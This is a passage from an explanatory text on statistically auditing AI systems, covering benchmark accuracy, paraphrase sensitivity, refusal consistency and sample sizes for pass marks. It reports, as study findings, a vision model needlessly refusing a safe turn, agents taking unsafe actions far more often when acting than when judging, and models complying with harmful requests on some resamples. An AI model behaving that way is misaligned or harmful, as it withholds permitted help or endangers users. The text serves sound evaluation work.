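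One way to make the population explicit is to write a program that generates it. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for this purpose. They start from what they call a probabilistic specification, for example that the probability of a safe response, over a stated distribution of prompts designed to elicit harm, is at least 0.99. In symbols, with $D$ as the distribution of prompts and $M(x)$ as the system's output distribution for prompt $x$:

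$$\Pr_{x \sim D,\; y \sim M(x)}\big[\,y \text{ is safe}\,\big] \ge 0.99$$

Under this claim, the average failure rate is at most 1%. To test it, the auditor draws $N$ independent prompts from $D$, counts the $k$ acceptable answers and computes a confidence interval from $k$ and $N$.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two small open models that interpret images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on driving scenes. In their program for braking in the rain, each run randomly selects either a barrier or an empty road, and a driving simulator turns the selection into a picture. The model then answers "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?" Because the program determines whether there is a barrier, it can grade the answer. After 200 runs, it computes the interval. Another auditor could run the same program and get new scenes from the same population.

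The probabilities in the program also affect a model's score. A useless model that always answers "yes" scores 50% if a barrier appears in half of the scenes, and 90% if barriers appear in nine out of ten.

When Qwen2-VL was asked whether a right turn was possible, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. Based on the observed scores, its average accuracy would be about 75% where one scene in ten is rainy and about 45% where half are. Someone driving in heavy rain could not rely on either average.

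Chaudhary and colleagues describe the rain result as a critical safety failure, but whether it is one depends on the standard. The road in these scenes was always clear, so the correct answer was always "yes", and in the failure they show, Qwen2-VL advised against turning because of poor visibility. Refusing to turn in heavy rain seems more of a nuisance than a danger. Llava's worst failure was plainly dangerous, because when shown a barrier, it answered that the road was clear and there was no need to stop. Even when a program defines the questions exactly, people can still disagree about whether it measures safety.

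Another of their experiments tested whether two small language models would reveal private email addresses. They took one answer to each prompt and found an interval of 94% to 99% for acceptable behaviour in both models. They also used Beaver, a tool that calculates upper and lower limits on the total probability of acceptable answers to a prompt. It works only for standards, such as not printing an email address, where later text can't undo a violation. Over ten sets of prompts, Beaver's interval averaged 52% to 76% for Qwen3 4B and 39% to 90% for Llama 3.2 3B.

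The results differ because the sampled answers came from the models' default settings for choosing words, while Beaver's limits cover everything the models could generate. The higher figure matters more to a customer who uses the default settings, and the lower one matters more to someone who can change them.

### From the test questions to the rest

Most auditors have a fixed list of questions, known as a benchmark, and no program that can generate more. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish two things that a score on such a list could estimate. Their report is number AI 800-3 from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Benchmark accuracy is the system's performance on exactly those questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the potential questions similar to them. If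 $p(q)$ is the probability of a correct answer to question $q$, the two quantities for a benchmark of $n$ questions are:

$$A_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(q_i) \qquad\qquad A_{\text{generalized}} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,[\,p(q)\,]$$

The second, generalized accuracy, is an average over the whole population of questions. Suppose that a system always answers 80 of 100 benchmark questions correctly and always fails on the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalized accuracy is still uncertain because another 100 questions from the same population might have been easier or harder. Wilson's method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87% for the generalized accuracy, and repeating the same 100 questions would not narrow it.

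Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who reads that one model beat another on a benchmark may therefore have no good evidence that the first model will do better on similar questions. The usual formula for the standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by $\sqrt{n}$, suits generalized accuracy but gives an interval that is too wide for benchmark accuracy.

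The report also recommends a statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models tested averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables of data and one about whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, their results were more consistent for each question but varied more between questions. The table results are therefore closer to System A, and the logic results are closer to System B.

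A wider interval helps only if the benchmark resembles a random sample of the population, but people usually write or select benchmark questions by hand. *IBIB* treats its questions as one batch from its own method of generating tasks, and says that its results do not extend to business tasks in general. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) adds that a benchmark usually contains only one wording of each question, so the auditor has sampled questions but not wordings. It proposes an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record and justify such assumptions. Messing treats both questions and wordings as samples from larger sets, but treats the model and temperature as fixed because evaluators usually choose them deliberately.

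### Steady rates in changing answers

All these quantities are probabilities, and a probability can stay the same while the text changes every time. A marketing study illustrates this. Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the audience-research company SparkToro, wanted to know whether businesses could sensibly track how often AI systems recommend them. He worked with Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe, which sells such tracking. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, hundreds of volunteers ran 2,961 queries on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search in November and December 2025. The 12 prompts asked for recommendations on subjects from chef's knives to cancer hospitals, and the volunteers ran each one 60 to 100 times per service.

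ChatGPT and Google returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. Some brands still appeared in most answers. Fishkin reports in SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), a recorded presentation of the study, that ChatGPT included the hospital City of Hope in 69 of 71 answers about cancer care, but put it first in only about a third. Google named SmartSites, a marketing agency, in 85 of 95 answers about consultants for online shops. Fishkin concluded that rankings were meaningless, but that it was reasonable to measure the share of answers mentioning a brand.

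Both results can hold at once. If 12 brands each have an independent 50% chance of appearing in an answer, there are 4,096 equally likely lists, so two answers almost never match. But in 100 answers, each brand will usually appear between 40 and 60 times.

Gumshoe had an obvious interest in the finding that tracking can work. So did SparkToro. Fishkin told the audience that his company had no stake in the matter, but the night before the presentation it had launched a feature that suggests prompts for customers to track. However, he had expected to find tracking pointless, and the team published its data and methods.

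A more important weakness for an audit is that the volunteers used their own accounts and settings, so the rates describe a mixture of systems. A later part of the study has the same problem. Gumshoe ran 142 people's differently worded requests for headphones through seven families of models, and Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers. A brand could reach 57% if four of the families always named it and the other three never did.

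City of Hope appeared in 97% of the answers, but that is also no evidence that it is the best hospital for a particular patient. To certify the advice, an auditor would need a standard that patients care about, such as whether every hospital in the answer treats their type of cancer. The auditor could then report the share of answers that meet that standard, even if every list were different.

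## Varying the wording and repeating the question

Once an auditor has decided what to claim about a system, they can repeat each question to measure how often the system fails on that exact input. They can also paraphrase the question to see whether the failure rate depends on its wording.

Suppose a homework assistant gives bad answers 9% of the time to "The best place to thaw a chicken is the" and 60% of the time to "where do i defrost chicken??" An auditor who asks the first version 1,000 times measures its failure rate precisely but learns nothing about the second. An auditor who asks each version once has a 36% chance of seeing two good answers. If only the second answer is bad, the auditor has to repeat both versions to find out whether the casual wording or chance caused it.

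### Producing paraphrases

People can write paraphrases by hand, but large tests need too many for that to be practical. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used about 265,000 paraphrases to test 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They instructed GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question and preserve its meaning.

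A model that rewords a question can change its meaning. "Where should I thaw a chicken?" and "What's the fastest way to thaw a chicken?" look alike, but "in the microwave" is a better answer to the second. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, therefore checked each paraphrase in several steps. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following a different hint each time, such as to reorder the clauses or sound casual. Software discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then had to confirm that the paraphrase and the original asked for the same thing, and a separate program checked that each followed from the other. They checked both directions because a paraphrase can lose a detail without contradicting the original, for example by turning a question about a stuffed chicken into one about any chicken.

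Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the software on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. The few per cent of doubtful pairs can matter a lot for a strong model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1's result on the original wording differed from its majority result across the wordings for 3.1% of questions. When the researchers kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 had also approved, the figure fell to 2.0%. For GPT-4.1-mini it fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, while for several weaker models it hardly changed. Some of a strong model's apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore come from paraphrases that slightly change the question. Auditors can guard against this by having a person read every paraphrase on which the result changed.

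These filters also exclude much of what real users type, such as misspellings, half-sentences and long explanations of why they are asking, so Faghih and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds. An auditor with access to an assistant's records can take wordings from those instead, which also suits a claim about the questions pupils actually send.

Some changes that look like rewording alter the kind of response requested. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 300 situations in which an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools, was about to do something such as upload a file. Each situation had a safe and an unsafe version that differed in one fact, such as whether a policy allowed the upload. When asked whether to allow or block the action, GLM-4.7-Flash blocked 59% of the unsafe actions and fewer than 1% of the safe ones. When asked simply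 to continue with the task, it chose the unsafe action 98% of the time.

All six models responded less to the safety fact when they chose an action freely than when they judged one. "Is it safe to upload this file?" and "Carry on with the task" are therefore not paraphrases of each other, even when both prompts contain the same facts. A certificate based on questions like the first covers the model's judgements but not its actions.

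### Scoring a set of wordings

Suppose there are $n$ questions with $k$ wordings each. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer to wording $j$ of question $i$ is acceptable and 0 if it is not. An auditor can then calculate three scores:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} c_{ij} \qquad \text{all} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_j c_{ij} \qquad \text{any} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_j c_{ij}$$

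If the system answers a question correctly in five of ten wordings, that question adds 0.5 to the first sum, 0 to the second and 1 to the third.

Faghih and colleagues calculated these scores for 13 models on four benchmarks, generating one answer to each wording at temperature zero. The table gives some of their results on SimpleQA, which contains short factual questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

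| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Average | All wordings | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8% | 80.3% | 69.8% | 87.6% |

The average stayed within 7.3 points of the score on the original wording, and usually within 5. The gap between "all" and "any" is far larger. Reasoning narrowed that gap for Qwen3 32B, although the last two rows cover different numbers of questions (388 and 275), so they are not strictly comparable.

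Averages stay steady partly because gains and losses cancel out. The small model Qwen3 1.7B correctly answered 65 of 385 TruthfulQA questions in their original wording. When the researchers took its most common result for each question across the wordings, the total was again 65, but 22 of these were questions it had originally missed, and 22 that it had originally answered correctly now counted as wrong. Reporting only the two totals would suggest that rewording had no effect.

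The average score is enough for a claim about the average failure rate, but a promise about every question requires the all-wordings score. Faghih and colleagues interpret the "any" score as a sign of what a model has learned but doesn't reliably retrieve. That may interest the model's developer, but it doesn't help a pupil whose wording got a wrong answer.

The all-wordings score also depends heavily on how many wordings the auditor tries. If a system has an independent 1% chance of failing on each wording, it answers every wording correctly for 91% of questions when there are 9 wordings, but for only 61% when there are 50. A published score needs to include the number of wordings. Published scores also need checking. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the paper gives an all-wordings score of 70% in one place and 87% in another, so its results on the two factual benchmarks are safer evidence.

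A more basic weakness is that the researchers attributed the variation to the wording without asking each version more than once as a control. Commercial models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Some of the changes might have appeared even if the researchers had asked the original question nine times.

### How sensitive are models to wording?

In 2023 Sclar and colleagues reported that trivial changes in a prompt's format could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure was the most extreme case among models of that time, but it helped establish the view that language models are very sensitive to phrasing, and Faghih and colleagues still cite it.

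Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the measured sensitivity came from rigid scoring. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options and count the highest as its choice, without checking what the model would write. If a prompt labels the options with numbers instead of letters, or leads the model to begin with "The answer is", this comparison can mark a model wrong even though it would have written the correct answer. Other tests search the model's written answer for an exact phrase and miss synonyms.

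The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which differed in their instructions and answer formats. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another language model compared the answers with the correct ones. This change in scoring also raised the average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

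On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a rule-based grader that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as those from the language model. Either kind of grader has to recognise a correct answer in any form. This is easier when there is a known correct answer to compare with, as in all of these tests, than when the grader has to judge whether an answer is "honest" or "safe".

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models, but their own human grading supports a narrower conclusion. Graders read the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Whether the answer was correct changed between templates for 27% of the questions, and for 48% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2's average barely moved, it changed for 7 of the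 50 questions.

Rigid scoring is also a less convincing explanation for changes in scores when only the question changes and the answer format stays fixed. Lunardi and colleagues tested this case and found that models' scores fell significantly on paraphrased questions, though their ranking stayed roughly the same. They took the most probable token as the answer, so their scoring has problems too. Six of their 34 models scored between 22% and 27% on every benchmark, about the same as always choosing the same option out of four, so the test probably measured very little for these models.

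The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. With a good grader, average scores change little when questions are reworded, and the 76-point swing is a poor guide to what an auditor should expect now. Results for individual questions do change, in both Hua and colleagues' data and Faghih and colleagues'. In Faghih and colleagues' study, larger models and models that reason before they answer were generally steadier, so current models are probably steadier still. But the newest models in these studies date from 2025, and an auditor who wants to make promises about a later model's results on individual questions has to measure them on that model.

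### Repeating the same question

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model refuses a harmful request on some attempts but not others. The study gave 876 requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, producing 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

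Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received at least two different labels across their 20 answers. The next table gives the same share for the five answers at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

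Some of these changes come from the grader. Qwen2.5 gave five identical answers at temperature zero to 154 of the requests, but the grader assigned different labels to the same text for 9 of them. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the share of requests that received different labels across the 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, averaged over the four models.

The changes were concentrated where the standard is unclear. In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By this definition, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 involving self-harm.

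Larsen then examined how far an evaluator can trust a single answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the most common label among all 20 answers in 92.5% of cases, and using three of the 20 raised agreement to 95.1%. When the comparison was limited to the five answers at the same temperature, a single answer matched the most common label in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. In the conclusion, Larsen recommends at least three answers per request, though the abstract advises more at higher temperatures.

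For a safety audit, three is usually far too few, because agreement with the most common label is the wrong target. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time. Its most common label is "refusal", and the majority among three answers will match that label more than 99% of the time. But the auditor wants to know about the other 5%. The chance that three independent answers include at least one failure is

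$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the auditor needs $n$ answers such that $1 - (1-f)^n \ge 0.95$, where $f$ is the failure rate. This gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

An auditor needs 59 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 5% of the time. With three answers, the auditor has an 87.5% chance of catching a failure that occurs half the time, but only a 49% chance of catching one that occurs a fifth of the time. Even Larsen's full set of 20 answers would have a 36% chance of missing a failure that occurs 5% of the time.

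Three repeats can still be enough for a fairly good estimate of the average failure rate. If each of the 876 requests had a 5% failure rate, three answers to each would contain about 131 failures, spread over about 125 requests. The other 751 would show no failures, but an auditor who listed them as requests the model always refuses would be wrong, because each would still fail 5% of the time.

A user who can press a button for a new answer can easily get the missed failures. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, at least one of the 20 answers fully complied. From the rates in these cases, Larsen calculated that a user would typically need about two attempts to get such an answer.

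### Telling an effect of wording from chance

If answers vary even when the question stays the same, a difference between the answers to two wordings may be due to chance. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a way to check this using a permutation test, which measures how often randomly regrouping the same answers would produce a difference as large as the real one.

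1. Ask the original question $k$ times and the reworded question $k$ times.
2. Measure how similar the original answers are to one another, and how similar they are to the answers under the new wording. Rauba and colleagues use a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Calculate how much these two collections of similarities differ. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart.
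4. Put all $2k$ answers together, split them at random into two groups of $k$, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Do this $B$ times.
5. Count the number of random splits, $b$, that give a difference at least as large as the real one, and calculate the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

If the wording has no effect, the real split of answers by wording should look like any random split. A small p-value means the real split is unusual compared with the shuffled ones. The test shuffles the answers rather than the similarities because each answer contributes to many similarities, so the similarities are not independent.

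Suppose an auditor collects five answers to each of two wordings of the chicken question and counts two answers as similar if they recommend the same place. The original wording gives "fridge" five times. The casual wording gives "fridge" once and "counter" four times. All 10 pairs of original answers match, but only 5 of the 25 pairs across the two wordings do. The auditor then tries all 252 ways to divide the ten answers into a first and a second group of five. Six of them produce a difference this large, so the p-value is 6/252, or 2.4%. This is below the usual threshold of 5%, so the auditor would conclude that the wording matters.

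If the casual wording had given "counter" three times instead of four, the p-value would have been 21/252, or 8.3%. The auditor could not have ruled out chance, even with observed failure rates of zero and 60%. With five answers per wording, an auditor can detect only very large effects, and a p-value above 5% doesn't show that two wordings are equivalent.

The procedure also treats the two wordings differently, because it measures similarity among the original answers but not among the new ones. If the auditor in the first example had called the casual wording the original, the same ten answers would have given a p-value of 4.8%. It is best to decide which wording to call the original before looking at the answers.

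The choice of similarity measure matters even more. "Thaw it in the fridge, never on the counter" and "Thaw it on the counter, never in the fridge" contain the same words, and a general similarity measure may rate them as nearly identical. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that their test can find only differences that the chosen measure picks up. For an audit, comparing the grader's verdicts often makes more sense, so that two answers count as similar if both pass or both fail.

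The main demonstration added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" to a medical question. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles changed the answers significantly, while two of the four non-medical roles did. Across nine models and eight roles, 18 of the 72 comparisons were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about three or four, so most of these effects are probably real, but nobody can tell which ones are not.

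The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. An auditor who compares 100 paraphrases with their originals would need a p-value of 0.05% or less for each. That requires at least 1,999 random splits, because the formula can't give a p-value that small with fewer. The splits cost almost nothing because they reuse the same answers, but finding an effect at the stricter threshold also takes more answers per wording, which adds to the cost. The same test can compare two versions of a model if the question stays fixed.

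### The same client with a different answer

A simpler way to judge the size of an effect is to compare it with the difference between two repeats of the same question. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) does this for financial advice from seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Financial advisers commonly ask clients how much risk they are willing to take, but people don't answer this question consistently. A US survey asked the same households in 2007 and 2009, with four possible answers, and 41% chose a different answer the second time. Bakshi and colleagues described 800 of these households to the models twice and asked what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. Both descriptions used the household's age, income and savings from 2007, but one gave its 2007 answer about risk and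 the other its 2009 answer.

When the researchers sent exactly the same description twice, the recommended percentage moved by an average of 0.6 to 4.2 points, depending on the model. Between the 2007 and 2009 answers, it moved by an average of 10 to 16 points across all households, many of which had given the same answer both times. For households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. An auditor who repeated one client's description 100 times would have found very steady advice and missed how much it moved when a household's answer changed.

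The researchers also rewrote the prompt in three ways for 100 of the households. They told the model to act in the client's best interest, had the client speak in the first person, or asked for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. The effect of the risk answer changed by only −1.4 to +2.5 points. This is evidence that a finding about current models can hold when the prompt is reworded. However, the effect is the gap between two pieces of advice, so it would stay the same if a new wording added ten points to both.

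A different answer about risk is not a paraphrase, and some change in the advice is reasonable. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treated each answer as a mixture of the client's real attitude and noise. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a person's two answers, and $R^2$ the share of the variation in answers that age, income and the other facts explain. The adviser should then give a change in the answer only this fraction of its full weight:

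$$\lambda = \frac{\rho - R^2}{1 - R^2} = \frac{0.47 - 0.21}{1 - 0.21} \approx 0.33$$

By this standard, the advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. But the calculation assumes that all of the change between 2007 and 2009 was noise, even though there was a financial crisis in between, and that a model gives the answer its full weight when told the answer is very reliable. If the correlation were 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5's advice would be about as steady as the standard requires. The measured movement of 10 to 16 points doesn't depend on these assumptions.

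Making the advice steadier can also make it worse. When the researchers warned the models that clients often change their answer, most models' advice moved less. But the models told clients who had refused to take any risk to put an average of 22% in stocks, up from 4%. A clarifying question worked better. In a scripted test, a client gave a different answer from last time and, when asked, said that it was a mistake. The average movement fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. The models still responded fully when the client confirmed that the change was deliberate, though real clients will not always reply so clearly.

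### The cost of a promise about each wording

An auditor might want to guarantee that no paraphrase in a test changes the failure rate by much. *GenOS* (Priami, 2026) gives a formula for a number of answers that is enough to guarantee this. The paper is about systems that write code, but the formula applies to any system whose answers an auditor can sort into classes.

Priami measures the difference between two output distributions by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all the classes. With only two classes, acceptable and unacceptable, this is simply the difference between the two failure rates. Suppose there are $m$ classes and $M$ pairs of wordings, and the auditor wants every estimated distance to be within $\tau$ of the true one. The probability that any of them is further off should be at most $\delta$. It is then enough to draw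 this many independent answers to each wording:

$$N \ge \frac{m^2}{2\tau^2}\,\ln\frac{4mM}{\delta}$$

For two classes, 100 pairs, a tolerance of 0.1 (10 percentage points) and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 1,940 answers per wording. With 200 wordings, the auditor needs about 387,000 answers. Using 1,000 pairs raises the number per wording only to about 2,400, but halving the tolerance to 5 points quadruples it. With 100 pairs, a tolerance of 1 point needs about 194,000 answers per wording.

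Priami's formula is cautious because it works for any number of classes and any probabilities. It is based on Hoeffding's inequality. When there are only two classes, the auditor can apply that inequality directly to the difference between the two failure rates, which lowers the requirement to about 830 answers per wording. If the auditor knows that the failure rates are near 5%, the usual normal approximation suggests about 115, but a tolerance of 10 points is not much use for rates that low.

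Estimating only the average effect of rewording takes far fewer answers. For the same 100 pairs and the same tolerance, four answers per wording, or 800 in total, are enough for a 95% chance of being right. The auditor could then say that rewording makes little difference on average, but not that it makes little difference to any particular question.

Generating 387,000 answers need not be expensive. Bakshi and colleagues paid about $98 for the 47,264 requests in their main audit and its checks, and at that price 387,000 answers would cost about $800. But their models only had to return a number, which software could read. If a person had to spend one minute grading each answer, the grading would take about 6,500 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

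## How many answers a pass mark needs

When people grade the answers, every extra answer costs money, so an auditor needs to know how few will do. Take the company's claim that its homework assistant breaks the district's food-safety rules in at most 1% of its answers. The auditor can draw questions at random from the pupils' requests, ask each one once in a new chat, and count the failures. Answers collected this way are independent, which keeps the arithmetic simple. (Repeats of one question tend to resemble one another, so they count for less.)

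### When every answer is acceptable

The simplest test passes the assistant only if it never fails. But an assistant that fails 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of giving 100 clean answers, so 100 is too few. The auditor can instead choose the number of answers, $n$, so that a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit, $p$, has only a 5% chance of a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

This calculation gave 59 answers for a failure rate of 5%. For a limit of 1%, it gives 298.07, which the auditor rounds up to 299.

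An auditor may prefer to allow one failure. If each answer fails with probability $p$, the chance of at most one failure in $n$ answers is $(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1}$. For a failure rate limit of 1%, it takes 473 answers to bring this chance down to 5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures, 95% confidence | At most one failure, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 90 |
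| 1% | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 46,050 |

Making the limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many answers, so an auditor needs other methods for failures much rarer than one in 10,000.

Clean results allow a shortcut. Taking logarithms of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, so the highest failure rate still compatible with $n$ clean answers is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and advise using it for more than 30 patients.

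The school district whose reviewers read 500 answers and found nothing wrong can apply the same rule. Its result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. At that rate, 20,000 pupils asking one question each would get about 120 bad answers.

As with a confidence interval, the 95% describes the method, not the particular system. If a hundred companies each submitted an assistant that failed 1% of the time, about five would pass.

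### When some answers fail

If a few answers fail, the auditor can report a confidence interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, uses the exact probabilities of each number of failures. Suppose the auditor sees $k$ failures in $n$ answers. The upper limit $p_U$ is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have only a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more would:

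$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.025 \qquad\qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i} = 0.025$$

Brainder's *Confidence intervals for Bernoulli trials* gives the limits of the confidence interval as quantiles of the beta distribution, which any spreadsheet can calculate. For 8 failures in 100 answers, the interval for the failure rate runs from 3.5% to 15.2%.

With no failures in 299 answers, the same method gives an upper limit of 1.2%, not 1%, because a two-sided interval allows 2.5% error at each end. An auditor who certifies only a maximum failure rate can put the whole 5% at the upper end, which makes 299 answers enough for a 1% limit. Auditors should say whether they used a one-sided or two-sided interval.

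Many evaluators use a simpler formula, which treats the observed failure rate $\hat p$ as if it followed a normal distribution, the bell curve:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This formula works well for large samples with plenty of failures. But if there are no failures, $\hat p$ is zero and so is the width of the interval. After 20 answers without a failure, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the exact interval extends to 16.8%.

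Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often the normal formula goes wrong. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies using the bell curve for large samples.) They simulated 80,000 sets of test results from systems with known success rates, using 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions per set. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

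That average is over success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so it understates the problem for an auditor looking for rare failures. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that when the true failure rate is 0.5%, the normal interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because the interval from one failure just reaches 0.5% with 591 observations and just misses it with 592, and a system with this failure rate produces exactly one failure in about 15% of tests of this size.

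Statisticians disagree about the best replacement. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's method or a Bayesian interval, because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the advantage of the extra width, which is that the coverage never falls below the stated level.

That guarantee seems worth having for a pass mark. A one-sided version of Wilson's method would let an auditor declare the failure rate below 1% after only 268 clean answers. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time produces 268 clean answers in 6.8% of tests, so the auditor would be wrong more often than the intended limit of 5%. The Bayesian method needs almost the same number of clean answers as the exact one. If the auditor first treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 298 clean answers give a 95% probability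 that the rate is below 1%. This probability describes the system itself, but it depends on the starting assumption.

### Good systems that fail and bad ones that pass

A test that allows no failures protects pupils but can reject a company's assistant even when it is well within the limit. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 answers.

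Manufacturers have long faced the same problem when they inspect a sample from a delivery of parts. In *acceptance sampling*, a buyer tests $n$ items and rejects the delivery if more than $c$ are defective. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines the producer's risk as the chance of rejecting a good delivery and the consumer's risk as the chance of accepting a bad one. To apply these definitions, the two sides have to agree on a defect rate that should pass and a higher one that should not. The operating characteristic curve plots the chance of acceptance at every possible defect rate, so both risks can be read from it.

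The table gives points on this curve for three tests of an assistant. A system with a 1% failure rate passes each test about one time in 20.

| True failure rate | 299 answers, no failures | 473 answers, at most 1 | 2,550 answers, at most 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | over 99% |
| 0.25% | 47% | 67% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 90% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

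The tests protect pupils about equally, but a company that built a good assistant benefits far more from the last one. A company confident that its assistant's failure rate is about 0.1% might choose 473 answers. One whose assistant fails 0.5% of the time would do better to pay for 2,550 answers or improve the assistant first.

*Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013), a guide for US military testers, shows how the sample grows as the two agreed rates move closer together. To pass equipment that works 90% of the time and fail equipment that works 80% of the time, with a 10% risk of a wrong decision for each side, testers need 86 trials and can allow 12 failures. To fail equipment that works 85% of the time, they need 288 trials.

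Truett complains that military requirements often state only one number. If the same rate is both what should pass and what should fail, the risk of wrongly failing equipment at that rate and the risk of wrongly passing it add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the other. For instance, testers might require equipment to work 90% of the time and allow two failures in 50 trials. Equipment that just meets the requirement then has an 11% chance of passing. Equipment that works 95% of the time fails half as often as the requirement permits, but still has only a 54% chance of passing.

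### China's pass mark

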